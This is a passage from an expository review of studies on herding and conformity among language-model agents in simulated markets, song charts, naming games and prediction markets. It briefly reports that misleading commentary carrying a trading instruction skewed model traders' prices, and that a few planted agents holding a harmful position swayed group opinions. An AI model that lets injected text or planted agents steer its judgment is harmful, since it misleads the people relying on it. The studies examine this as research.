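Most of this happened because the models often made the mistake of calculating the asset's value from the signal's accuracy alone, as if nobody had traded before them. Calculated that way, the asset is always worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one.

When news is certain, a single purchase raises the price to 70. A trader who uses this rule then sees no profit in buying on good news and does nothing. After two purchases the price is 84, above both 70 and 30, so the trader sells whatever the signal. In one session, two agents decided to buy on either signal at a price of 15.52, and one of them reasoned that the asset was worth 30 even with a bad signal. But that price already reflects two more sales than purchases. Another bad signal lowers the value to about 7, so buying on it would lose about 8 on average.

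The same rule does far better when news is uncertain, because the dealer moves the price slowly. Purchases must outnumber sales by six before the price rises above 70. Until then, a trader who values the asset at 70 or 30 buys on good news and sells on bad. The models' rise from 61% to 97%, and then to 99% with a fixed price, may therefore have come from the price spending more time between 30 and 70 rather than from better reasoning.

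Traders also lose money when they miss the information in past trades. Hansen and Lee describe a market with uncertain news where the price was about 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 planned to sell on a bad signal, valuing the asset at 30 and expecting a profit of almost 32. The correct value was 83, so the sale would lose 21 on average. The earlier trades were good evidence because Claude 3.7 had followed its signals in every decision in this market.

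The models' written reasons support this account, although they may not be what produced the decisions. Hansen and Lee had Claude 3.7 classify these reasons. In the market with uncertain news, both Claude models computed the value from the signal alone in 99% of their explanations, Nova Pro in 66% and Llama 3 in 4%. Llama 3 tended to argue more loosely that good news made buying a good deal. That reasoning was enough for it to get the best score in the market with certain news, where a trader who ignores the price and acts on the signal makes the best possible decision every time.

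This mistake is nearly the reverse of the one in the legal trials, where models gave other people's verdicts too much weight. The prompt in those trials presented the verdicts as expert advice, whereas the evidence in the market was a list of trades and a price, and a model had to infer that these were informative.

The gap between models and people is also less secure than it appears in the main table. Hansen and Lee repeated the market with certain news over ten sessions instead of four. The models' rate of following both signals fell from 61% to 45%, and their cascade trading rose from 9% to 20%, close to the professionals' 46% and 19%. Four sequences of random signals are a small sample, and a model that sells above 70 will look more or less rational depending on how often the signals push the price that high.

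### Telling the models when to herd

A financial firm would try to tune its trading model for profit. To simulate this, Hansen and Lee added a line to the prompt whenever herding was optimal under their formulas. The line told the model to follow the herd and trade the same way whichever signal it received. With this instruction, the models herded in 47% of decisions when news was uncertain. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 herded in 75%, Claude 3.7 in 40%, and Nova Pro in none. Nova Pro usually acted on one signal and did nothing on the other.

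This tests whether a model takes advice, since the prompt supplied the answer. It doesn't show whether a model could learn to interpret past trades on its own. Hansen and Lee conclude that models are "averse to herding", but a simpler explanation for the unguided runs is that the models never noticed the opportunity. Nova Pro's refusal to follow explicit advice is better evidence of aversion.

Guidance raised the average expected profit from 3.8 to 15 lire (the experiment's currency), but much of that gain may be an artefact of the formula for expected profit. The formula treats every past purchase as a sign of good news, which is reasonable when traders follow their signals. Guided traders bought the asset whether their signal was good or bad, so their purchases gave no information about its value, but the formula still raised the expected value after each one.

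Some of the advice also seems to have been wrong. Herding requires a lead of two trades, so it cannot be profitable before the third round. At most 75% of decisions could therefore qualify, but Hansen and Lee report 87.5% for three of the four models. Their results also include guided trades against the majority, which the theory never recommends.

### Red for good news, green for bad

The colour of a signal should make no difference if the instructions explain what it means. To test this, Hansen and Lee replaced white and blue with green for good news and red for bad, and the results hardly changed. They then swapped the two colours, so that red meant good news and green meant bad.

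When red stood for good news, the average rate of following both signals fell to 20% when news was certain and 51% when it was uncertain. About a quarter of all decisions were exactly backwards, almost all of them made by Claude 3.5, which sold on good news and bought on bad every time. It evidently acted on the usual meaning of the colours rather than the one in its instructions.

Llama 3 failed differently. It often bought on both good and bad signals, and in the market with a fixed price it always made the same trade on both. At a price of 99, one agent argued that the rising price and earlier purchases made the asset a good buy even with a bad signal. This kind of herding was absent from the main experiment, and it appeared in a market where it could only lose money. Nova Pro stayed mainly rational only in the market with uncertain news, though Hansen and Lee describe it as mainly rational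 without that qualification. In the other two markets, it followed both signals less than 1% of the time, mostly acting on one and doing nothing on the other.

Claude 3.7 did much better, following both signals in 63% to 100% of decisions depending on the market. Hansen and Lee suggest that the problem may shrink as models improve, but later work gives some reason for caution. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed models irrelevant images before they chose between a safe asset and a risky one. Cheerful images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points, even though the models' stated probabilities stayed close to the correct ones.

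### Whether markets would have fewer bubbles

Hansen and Lee speculate that there could be fewer bubbles caused by herding if AI advises more investors or trades for them. The experiment supports part of this idea. Under neutral labels and without guidance, these four models almost never bought because others had bought.

But the experiment leaves out much of what else a bubble needs. Each participant trades only once, so nobody can buy an overpriced asset hoping to resell it for more, as traders can in the markets of Henning and colleagues. The dealer is a computer that updates the price by formula. Neither main treatment includes uncertainty about the quality of traders' information, which Avery and Zemsky identify as a source of serious mispricing.

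To estimate how these decisions would affect prices, Hansen and Lee simulated markets of 100 rounds in which traders made each class of decision about as often as the models or people had in the experiment. Prices reached the true value faster with the models' rates than with the human rates, and a half-and-half mixture also did well. The typical error was smallest with uncertain news and the guided models' rates, at 0.04 after 100 rounds. But in a few of those runs, traders herded on wrong signals and the price ended almost 100 points from the true value.

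These simulations assume that the rates stay constant as the price moves. If the models value the asset at 70 or 30, that assumption fails as the price nears those values. In a market made up entirely of such traders, the price could never rise above 70 when news is certain, because nobody would buy at that price. When news is uncertain, the price would stop at about 72. Such a market would have no bubbles, but its price would stay at least 28 points from the true value however many signals the traders held.

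The models did not follow the rule that strictly, and some prices in the experiment went well beyond those limits. In a longer run of 20 rounds with uncertain news, the models made no cascade trades, which favours the simulation. In ten sessions of eight rounds, 3.7% of decisions were contrarian trades, as the rule would predict once prices passed 70. The experiments are too short to be conclusive.

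Another problem is that every trader in the experiment gets an independent signal. In a real market, many copies of a model may read the same news and make the same mistake without looking at one another's trades. Hansen and Lee set this correlation aside in 2025 and even suggested that AI might make reactions to news more varied. Their revised draft adds that traders' signals could become more alike if they use AI to interpret the news.

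The March 2026 draft and Lee's slides from that June still report only the original four models. The herding experiment appears not to have been run with later ones, so it is unknown whether current models still overlook past trades. A model can make this mistake without being weak at arithmetic, as Claude 3.7 did while reasoning at length, but better models may well avoid it.

There is newer evidence on correlated trading. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between price and fundamental value. What remained was more alike in pairs of more capable models, whether or not the same company had made both. If *ρ* is the average correlation of these leftover trades and *σ*² their variance, the variance of the average over *N* traders is

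(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

Adding traders shrinks the first term but not the second. In their data the second term was about half the variance of a single model, so adding traders could remove only about half of that variance, however many were added.

Ross and colleagues then put Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini models into simulated markets with traders who bought and sold at random. The models could see the fundamental value, and the more of them there were, the closer the price stayed to it. When all of the models read commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high, the average pricing error in markets made up entirely of models rose to between five and seven times the level with random traders alone. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with all of them under neutral commentary.

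The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so some of this was the models following that instruction. Still, a whole market went wrong without any trader copying another, and a test for herding would not have detected it.

Using several models might reduce such shared errors, but agents from one model family can still place most of the orders. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, ran markets with five agents from each of three model families. When they added explanatory text to an announcement of layoffs, the Mistral agents traded at 75% of their opportunities, up from 14%, and their share of the orders in that round rose from 18% to 57%. They did not measure the effect on price accuracy.

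## Choosing songs while seeing what earlier agents recommended

Unlike a rising market price, which discourages copying, a song's download count encourages it. A high count makes the song easier to notice without making it more expensive for the next listener, so a small early lead can grow.

### Eight histories of one music chart

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called Music Lab and recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a site for teenagers. Visitors saw the names of 48 songs by unknown bands. They chose which ones to play, rated each from one to five stars and could then download it. Some visitors entered an independent world, which showed only the names. The rest entered one of eight influence worlds, which also showed how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each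 song. Each world kept its own counts, starting from zero, so the researchers could observe eight separate runs of the same market.

They ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid, in random positions. In the second, the influence worlds listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much more noticeable.

Success was more unequal in all 16 influence worlds than among people choosing alone. The Gini coefficient, one measure of this inequality, runs from 0, when every song has the same share of downloads, to almost 1, when a single song has them all. Hashemi and colleagues later calculated from the same data that the coefficient was about 0.19 without influence, and that influence raised it by 0.15 with the grid and by 0.31 with the ranked list.

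Success was also harder to predict, because the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. The songs that did best in the independent world rarely did badly in the others, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues suggest that this is why experts are so poor at picking hits. They argue that when people can see what others chose, markets "do not simply aggregate pre-existing individual preferences".

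### When an undeserved lead shrinks

An option's lead can fade even when people respond to it. According to Van de Rijt's *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), an inferior option holds its lead only if the next people choose it at least as often as earlier people did.

Suppose only 15% of people prefer option A to option B when they choose alone, but by chance 95% of the first group choose A. If the second group gives equal weight to its own taste and to A's popularity, 55% of its members will choose A, which is still far more than 15%. If the two groups are the same size, A's overall share falls to 75%. Only 45% of the third group will then choose A, and A's overall share will keep falling.

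Van de Rijt found this pattern in several well-known experiments on conformity. In the urn games of Goeree and colleagues, when about 90% of earlier guesses were for the wrong urn, 77% of the next players also chose it. For Music Lab, he split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the ranking in the independent world. The correlation was higher for the later half in 15 of the 16 worlds. On average, it rose from 0.63 to 0.78 in worlds with the grid and from 0.57 to 0.66 in worlds with the ranked list. Samples from the independent world of the same size as the later half gave correlations of 0.79 for the grid and 0.75 for the ranked list. By the later half, the distortion had therefore almost disappeared in the grid worlds but not in the ranked-list worlds.

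In a harsher follow-up test, Salganik and Watts inverted the chart partway through, giving the most popular song the lowest count and the bottom position. Among the second half of visitors who saw the false chart, the original top song was already ahead of the original bottom song, by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

Download counts may have helped listeners find good songs. Van de Rijt points out that the first visitors had no guidance and could try only a few of the 48 songs, so many missed the best ones. Later visitors tended to try popular songs, which were better than average. His evidence comes from settings where people could easily choose an unpopular option, and he expects that a popular option's lead could last where feedback is stronger.

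### Thirteen models read the lyrics

Hashemi and colleagues rebuilt Music Lab with language models as the visitors. Every count an agent saw came from the choices of earlier agents in its world, not from scripted advisers, so one agent's mistake could spread to later ones.

The researchers created 48 new songs with the music generator Suno, so that the songs could not be in any model's training data, and gave the agents only the titles and lyrics. Each agent first saw all 48 titles and chose four. It then read the lyrics of those four and decided whether to recommend each one. Each recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent's turn.

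The experiment ran 17 worlds for each of 13 models, with 12,960 agents per model. In one independent world, 1,440 agents saw no counts. In eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw the counts beside titles in random order. Eight strong-influence worlds of the same size listed the titles by popularity, and one sentence in the prompt explained the order. Personas varied the agents' tastes, but all agents in a world were copies of the same model.

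Agents saw the counts both when they chose titles and when they judged the lyrics, so popularity could influence them twice. The choice of titles matters a great deal because an agent can recommend only the songs it selects.

### Measuring divergence and unpredictability with two songs

Hashemi and colleagues use one measure for how far an influence world departs from independent choice and another for how much the influence worlds differ from each other. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If song *i* has a share *pᵢ* of the recommendations in an influence world and *qᵢ* in the independent world, then

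*D* = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*)

It is zero when the shares are identical. (The researchers add half a recommendation to every song's count first, since a song with no independent recommendations could otherwise make *D* infinite.)

In a hypothetical market with only two songs, X and Y, agents choosing alone give X 60% of their recommendations and Y 40%. In one influence world, X gets an early lead and ends with 90%, so the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.23. In a second world, Y gets the early lead and ends with 90%, so the divergence is 0.55. The second divergence is larger because the final shares reverse the agents' independent preference rather than exaggerate it.

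Unpredictability, *U*, is the difference in a song's share between two influence worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and all songs. Each song's share differs by 0.8 between these two worlds, so *U* is 0.8. If X had ended with a 90% share in both worlds, the average divergence would still be 0.23, but *U* would be zero.

High divergence between the influence worlds and the independent one could be harmless on its own. Agents pick songs by their titles, but the counts come from agents who have read the lyrics, so the counts could lead agents to a song with excellent lyrics that they would have overlooked because of its dull title. The influence worlds should then still agree with each other, because the same songs have good lyrics in every world. High unpredictability, where the influence worlds disagree with each other, is therefore better evidence of a runaway cascade.

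### How far the models followed the counts

All 13 models diverged from their independent choices under both kinds of influence. Their average divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The ratio fell because human divergence more than tripled between the grid and the ranked list, while the models' rose by about two-thirds.

Under strong influence, the average divergence was 1.19. If 48 songs had equal shares in the independent world, a divergence of 1.19 would mean that about 15 of them now shared all the recommendations equally. At the human level of about 0.3, 36 songs would share them equally.

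Models that reason before answering stayed closer to people. The eight non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as much as the five reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as much under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 nearly matched the human level, while Gemma 3 4B, the smallest of Google's open Gemma models in the study, reached more than eight times that level.

The worlds also differed greatly from each other. Under strong influence, *U* averaged 0.024 across the models, compared with 0.003 for independent choices. These numbers look small because the average song's share is only 0.021. Making one strong-influence world match another would require moving about 57% of its recommendations to different songs, compared with about 7% for two independent groups of the same size.

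Non-reasoning models were more than twice as unpredictable as people. Reasoning models were only a little more unpredictable than people on average. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people. Inequality also rose less with reasoning models than with people. So the claim that language models herd more than humans holds mainly for non-reasoning models.

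Two checks suggest the results do not depend on small details of the set-up. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 slightly increased divergence among the non-reasoning models, from 1.62 to 1.75, so random answers did not cause the divergence. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced average divergence from 1.19 to 0.75, which fits the idea that the choice of titles is a bottleneck. Unpredictability fell much less, from 0.024 to 0.020.

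### The first thirty agents

If early choices decide the outcome, the first few agents' recommendations in a world should predict those of the rest. Hashemi and colleagues compared songs' shares among the first 30 agents with their shares among all later agents, and did the same for Music Lab's human visitors. They also measured how well a song's appeal (its share in the independent world) predicted its share under social influence.

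| Correlation with songs' shares under influence | People | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal, weak influence | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Appeal, strong influence | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| First 30 participants, weak influence | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| First 30 participants, strong influence | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Under weak influence, a song's appeal predicted human choices much better than the first 30 visitors' choices did. Early choices were the better predictor for 12 of the 13 models, all except GPT-5, and under strong influence they were better for people and every model. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices had a correlation of 0.998 with the songs' later shares, while appeal had a correlation of only 0.118.

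Copying explains only part of the high correlations for the first 30 agents. Agents that run on one model have similar tastes, so early and late agents would agree to some extent even without seeing any counts. People's independent choices were spread more evenly over the songs, so any 30 of them predict the rest less well. The gap between the two kinds of correlation is more informative, and under strong influence it averaged 0.19 for reasoning models and 0.60 for non-reasoning models.

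### Capability and self-correction

More capable models herded less. Hashemi and colleagues ranked the models by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, general problem-solving and work as an agent. The rank correlation between this score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weak-influence correlation fell just short of statistical significance. The correlation between the score and unpredictability relative to independent choice was about −0.7 in both conditions.

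The effects of capability and reasoning are hard to separate with only 13 models, because the reasoning models had an average capability score of 32 and the others 11. Two reasoning models, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-R1, help a little because they each scored only 19, below the non-reasoning Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Under strong influence, DeepSeek-R1 still diverged less than every non-reasoning model but GPT-5 nano did not, so only the DeepSeek-R1 result favours reasoning as the explanation.

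Hashemi and colleagues expect more capable models to resist influence better on simple tasks like this one, but they warn that harder tasks, direct conversation and rewards for conforming could increase that influence again.

More capable models did not reliably self-correct. The researchers applied van de Rijt's test, which compares the first and second halves of each world's recommendations with the independent ranking. Under strong influence, the models' average change was close to zero, with some worlds moving towards the independent ranking and others moving away. People had moved towards the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds.

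This result is serious for the models whose shares moved furthest from those of agents choosing independently, because hundreds of later agents did not undo the early choices. It is less worrying for models such as GPT-5, whose shares stayed close to the independent ones even when agents saw earlier recommendations, so there was less to correct. Hashemi and colleagues also note that a longer run might have corrected the shares.

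Van de Rijt's explanation is that human leads shrank because enough people followed their own taste over the chart. This may be one reason the agents' results differed, since copies of one model vary less from one another than people do, even with assigned personas. The researchers did not test mixed populations, so it is unknown whether using several models would restore some of that independence.

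### What the human comparison can support

The human visitors heard songs by real bands, while the agents read lyrics that Hashemi and colleagues had generated for the experiment. People downloaded songs for themselves, but agents recommended them to others. People could try as many songs as they liked and tried just under four on average, whereas agents had to choose exactly four. In the weak condition, people saw the songs in a grid and agents saw them in a list. Because of these differences, Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a qualitative benchmark and say that only a human experiment with the same materials could settle the comparison.

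The "nine times" figure is therefore not a reliable measure of how much more models conform than people. Lyrics without music may give a reader less information, which would make anyone rely more on the counts. The comparisons among models are more reliable because all of them saw the same songs and instructions.

In the independent world with a single-column list, people strongly preferred songs near the top, but most models chose almost evenly from all positions. People were therefore probably responding partly to position when they chose from the ranked list. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that the strong-influence comparison may understate how much more the models responded to popularity itself. They suggest testing this directly by listing the least popular songs first.

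### Agreeing on a letter

The song agents could prefer one lyric to another. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) removed that basis for choosing in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, which *Science Advances* published in 2026. Each agent supports one of two opinions, called "k" and "z", and the group starts evenly split. A program picks an agent at random, shows it every other agent's current opinion and asks which opinion it wants to support. The prompt does not ask for agreement, and the agent has no memory of earlier rounds.

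If *m* is the share of agents supporting "k" minus the share supporting "z", the probability that an agent chooses "k" is close to

½[1 + tanh(*βm*)]

for nine of the ten models. De Marzo and colleagues call *β* the majority force. When 60% of the group supports "k", *m* is 0.2. An agent with *β* = 2 then chooses "k" 69% of the time, so the majority tends to grow. With *β* = 0.5 the agent chooses it only 55% of the time and the majority tends to shrink. The dividing line is *β* = 1. This is van de Rijt's condition again, applied to options of equal quality.

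A majority can grow without becoming unanimous, because a few agents keep switching at random. De Marzo and colleagues show that a group of *N* agents reaches full agreement in a reasonable time only if *β* exceeds roughly ½ ln *N*, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models *β* also falls as the group grows, so it drops below this threshold at a critical size of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its critical size at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

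The "human scale" in the title is a limit of about 200, taken from anthropologist Robin Dunbar's work on how many relationships a person can maintain. The letter task had no human participants, so the study does not show that models follow a majority more than people would.

The more capable models followed the majority more in this experiment but less in the song experiment. The two studies used different models, but a difference between the tasks could also explain the contrast. When agents choose between two meaningless letters, the majority's choice is the only information in the prompt that distinguishes the options. Agents choosing songs can also judge the lyrics, and more capable models may be better at using them.

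### How group size changes the outcome

In the letter task, every agent sees the whole group. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied agents that meet only in pairs. In their version of the naming game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings.

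An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five meetings can have only 1,365 possible memories, including the empty one. Flint and colleagues extracted each model's probability of choosing each word given each memory, which let them simulate thousands of agents without calling the model again. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B on word pairs with social associations, such as "her" and "his".

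The groups almost always agreed on a word, but often not as the agents' first choices would suggest. Some groups exaggerated an initial preference, others developed a preference when their members had started out neutral, and a few reversed their initial preference. Given the words "straight" and "gay", a Llama agent with no memory preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". This can happen because an agent makes its first choice before any meetings, while its later choices depend on how the model responds to matches and mismatches.

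Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with a hundred, and a figure that rounds to 100% with a thousand. A few chance meetings can decide the result in a small group, but their effects average out as the group grows, so the model's built-in tendencies decide it.

This seems to conflict with the song experiment, where worlds of 720 agents still ended up very different from one another. The order of play probably explains it. In the naming game, adding agents adds more first choices that nobody has influenced. Song agents choose one after another, and everyone after the first 30 sees the counts those 30 left, so adding agents to the end of the queue does not average out the chance differences in the early choices.

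### Why conformity is not failed aggregation

Neither study can show that a group wasted its members' knowledge, because the members had none to pool. A group that agrees on "k" has done no worse than one that agrees on "z". In the naming game, agents earn points by agreeing, so a group whose members all say the same word has succeeded, even if they would have started with the other word.

The size of *β* is also a poor guide to how much evidence a model would give up in order to conform, because an agent choosing between two meaningless letters loses nothing by joining the majority. In the urn game, an agent whose ball contradicts the majority holds evidence that the others could use, so the group can do worse than it would by pooling its information. The song experiment comes closer to a test of aggregation, since it shows groups departing from their own independent judgments, but those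 judgments have no correct answer either.

In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo described the letter task's limits in similar terms: "no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". Dolan also reports two follow-ups with more at stake. In one, models that could always tell which of two lines matched a reference line became likely to give the wrong answer when told a group had chosen it. In the other, groups of 50 agents discussed real issues such as environmental policy, using the same method of showing opinions and asking again. The groups often settled for long periods on positions their members would not have favoured alone. A few agents programmed to hold a harmful position could bring the whole group to adopt it, and the group kept that position after the experimenters removed those agents.

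### When the best option changes

In *Context-Dependent Parameter Modulation and Phase Transition-like Behavior in Social Learning*, Horibe, Abe and colleagues (2026) used a task in which agents do have something to learn from each other. The task was a multi-armed bandit, in which players repeatedly choose among options and learn the payoffs only by trying them. The payoffs also changed during the game, so a group that had found the best option needed to keep checking the others.

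GPT-5.2 agents soon stopped exploring and conformed strongly, and their groups locked in to a choice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents kept exploring. In mixed groups, behaviour changed abruptly at a ratio of two GPT agents to three Claude agents. At that ratio, the Claude agents behaved much as they did in all-Claude groups. The GPT agents' behaviour varied greatly with the number of Claude agents in the group. Results from single-model groups would therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves in mixed groups.

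Lock-in can be sensible while payoffs stay the same, since exploring wastes turns on worse options. But once payoffs change, a group that no longer tries the alternatives has no new evidence about them to share, even if it is good at pooling evidence.

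## A prediction market in which three traders each hold part of the answer

A prediction market has a correct answer, unlike the song and letter experiments. Traders buy and sell a security that pays a fixed sum if a stated event occurs, so they can read its price as a probability.

### Human traders with half a clue each

In *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, Plott and Sunder (1988) gave human traders an asset whose payoff depended on whether the state was x, y or z. If the state was y, half of the traders learned that it was not x and the other half that it was not z. Nobody knew the state, but any two traders with different clues could have worked it out together.

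An earlier draft, Plott and Sunder (1983), gives the payoffs. In one market, twelve students in Ahmedabad traded an asset worth 50 francs (the experiment's currency) in state x, 240 in state y and 490 in state z, all equally likely. Suppose the state is y. Traders who know it is not x value the asset at 365, the average of 240 and 490. Those who know it is not z value it at 145, the average of 50 and 240. If traders rely only on their own clues, the first group will bid the price up to 365. If the price reflects both clues, it will be 240.

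Prices came close to the pooled value when the asset paid every holder the same amount, as in this example, and when there were three securities that each paid out in only one state. They did not when a single asset paid different traders different amounts. Plott and Sunder suspect that traders need to be able to tell why others are buying. When payoffs differ, an eager buyer may have good news or may simply get a higher payoff from the asset.

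Later work suggests that human markets aggregate information less reliably than the original experiments indicated. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019), in *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, point out that the original results came from only a few observations, and their own larger experiment largely failed to reproduce them. They did find reliable aggregation when they combined features of the original markets in a new way, but they call it "fragile". Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, estimated from a large number of market experiments that prices incorporated almost all of the traders' public information but less than half of their private information.

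Private information can fail to reach the price because the people or models that hold it don't trade. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* modelled its market on Plott and Sunder's and gave each GPT-5.2 agent a private count of successes in 200 random draws. In pilot runs, agents described as having low risk tolerance rarely traded, and the author removed them from the experiment.

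Galanis makes it easier to trade. His three traders take turns, and a computerised market maker always offers them a price.

### A market maker that rewards honest prices

The market maker follows the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed. It sells Yes shares, which pay £1 if the answer to the market's question is Yes, and No shares, which pay £1 if the answer is No. If traders hold *q*ᵧ Yes shares and *q*ₙ No shares, the price of a Yes share is

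*p* = e^(*ηq*ᵧ) / (e^(*ηq*ᵧ) + e^(*ηq*ₙ))

and the price of a No share is 1 − *p*. The constant *η* sets how quickly the price moves, and Galanis uses 0.01. When the two quantities are equal the price is 0.50, and each Yes share that a trader buys raises it a little. To raise the price from *p*₀ to *p*₁, a trader has to buy

(1/*η*) ln[*p*₁(1 − *p*₀) / (*p*₀(1 − *p*₁))] shares

at a total cost of

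(1/*η*) ln[(1 − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₁)].

Moving the price from 0.50 to 0.75 therefore takes 100 × ln 3 (about 110) shares and costs 100 × ln 2 (about £69). If the answer is Yes, the shares pay £110 and the trader makes about £41. If the answer is No, the trader loses the £69.

A trader who thinks Yes has a 75% chance expects a profit of about £13 from this trade. Stopping at 0.60 would bring in about £8 on average, and going on to 0.90 only about £4. The trader does best by moving the price exactly to their own belief. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) explains that this holds for any risk-neutral trader who considers only the current trade. The trader's profit equals the score of the new price minus the score of the old one, under a scoring rule that gives forecasters their highest expected reward for stating their true probability.

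Galanis measures accuracy on the same logarithmic scale. The log error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the final price gave to the true outcome. The error is zero when that probability is 100%, 0.02 at 98%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%. It would be infinite at 0%, so Galanis caps it at about 34.5.

In one published transcript, the first trader bought far more shares than its own estimate justified. It correctly worked out that Yes had a 75% chance, but then bought 534 shares, which raised the price from 0.50 to about 0.995, on the grounds that this was "still below my true belief". It paid £465 for shares that were worth about £400 by its own estimate. The other two traders then bought 500 shares each at close to £1. The answer was Yes, so the price was right, but the first trader had pushed it there knowing only one of the three relevant facts.

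### When the price should reveal everything

With some securities, traders can fail to pool what they know even if they are honest and reason perfectly. Suppose two traders each see one of two coin tosses, and a security pays £1 if the coins match. Whichever side a trader sees, the chance of a match is 50%. Neither trader has a reason to move the price from £0.50, so neither learns anything from the other, although together they know the answer.

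*Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) uses an example of this kind to define separable securities. A security is non-separable if, under some starting beliefs, every trader expects the same value whatever their private signal, even though the true value may be different. Otherwise, it is separable.

Ostrovsky proves that the price of a separable security approaches the pooled-information value in every equilibrium, where no trader could do better by changing strategy alone. This holds for any starting price, whether traders think only about the current round or plan ahead. Roughly, if the price settled anywhere else, at least one trader would expect to profit from moving it, and a trader who kept passing up that profit would not be following the best strategy.

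Ostrovsky's theorem assumes that traders trade endlessly, reason without error and agree on the initial odds. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that its guarantee can fail when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike unknown odds. In their prediction market experiment, the starting price affected how much information the market aggregated. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) add that a small change in traders' private information can make a separable security non-separable. The theorem is therefore a demanding benchmark for a market of language models and does not predict how one will behave.

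### Four versions of one question

In each of Galanis's markets, traders bet on whether Company X's profits will exceed 1 million next quarter. The answer depends on three facts: whether sales exceed 1 million in country A, in country B and in country C. Each fact is equally likely to be true or false. All the traders know how the facts determine the answer and which facts each trader has learned about, but not what the others learned.

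| Version | Answer is Yes if | Each trader knows | Actual facts | Correct answer | Predicted prices after traders 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two facts are true | One fact | All true | Yes | 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | All three are true | One fact | A and B true, C false | No | 0.25, 0.50, 0 |
| Hard | All three are true | One fact | All true | Yes | 0.25, 0.50, 1 |
| Very Hard | Exactly two are true | Two facts | All true | No | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |

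The predicted prices assume that each trader moves the price to their own belief and that all three traders know this. All four securities are separable, so in theory the price reaches the correct answer in every version.

In the Easy market, trader 1 knows that A is true. The answer is Yes if at least one of the other two facts is also true, which has a 75% chance, so trader 1 sets the price at 0.75. Trader 1 would have chosen 0.25 if A were false, so trader 2 can infer from the price that A is true. Trader 2 also knows that B is true and therefore raises the price to 1.

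The Hard market is less intuitive because good news first lowers the price. Trader 1 again knows that A is true, but the other two facts must also be true, so the chance of Yes is only 25%. The market starts at 0.30, 0.50 or 0.70, and trader 1 has to bring the price down to 0.25. If A were false, the right price would be 0, so the next trader has to distinguish a fall to 0.25, which indicates that A is true, from a fall to 0.

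The Medium market starts with the same two moves, but trader 3 knows that C is false, which settles the answer whatever the others know. Since trader 3 always trades last, the final price can be correct even if trader 3 ignores everything the others did. Success in this version shows that a model understands the rule and acts on it, but not that the group pooled its information.

### The information in an unchanged price

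The Very Hard market is based on the "dirty faces" puzzle, which is often told with hats. Three girls each wear a red or white hat, and each can see only the other two hats. All three hats are red. A teacher announces that at least one hat is red and asks each girl in turn whether she knows the colour of her own hat. The first two say no. The third can then work out that her hat is red.

The third girl supposes that her own hat is white. The second girl would then have seen one red hat and one white one. She had also heard the first girl say that she didn't know her own colour. If the second and third girls had both worn white, the first girl would have known that hers was red. The second girl would therefore have concluded that her own hat was red. She did not, so the third girl's hat cannot be white.

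In the market, each trader knows the two facts that belong to the other traders' countries, just as each girl sees the other two hats. If everyone reasons perfectly, trading goes as follows:

1. Trader 1 sees that B and C are true. The answer is Yes only if A is false, so trader 1 sets the price at 0.50. After seeing one true and one false fact, trader 1 would also have chosen 0.50, but after seeing two false facts the right price would have been 0. Everyone therefore learns that B and C are not both false.
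2. Trader 2 sees that A and C are true. The answer now depends on B. The first price doesn't help, because trader 2 already knew that C was true, so the price stays at 0.50.
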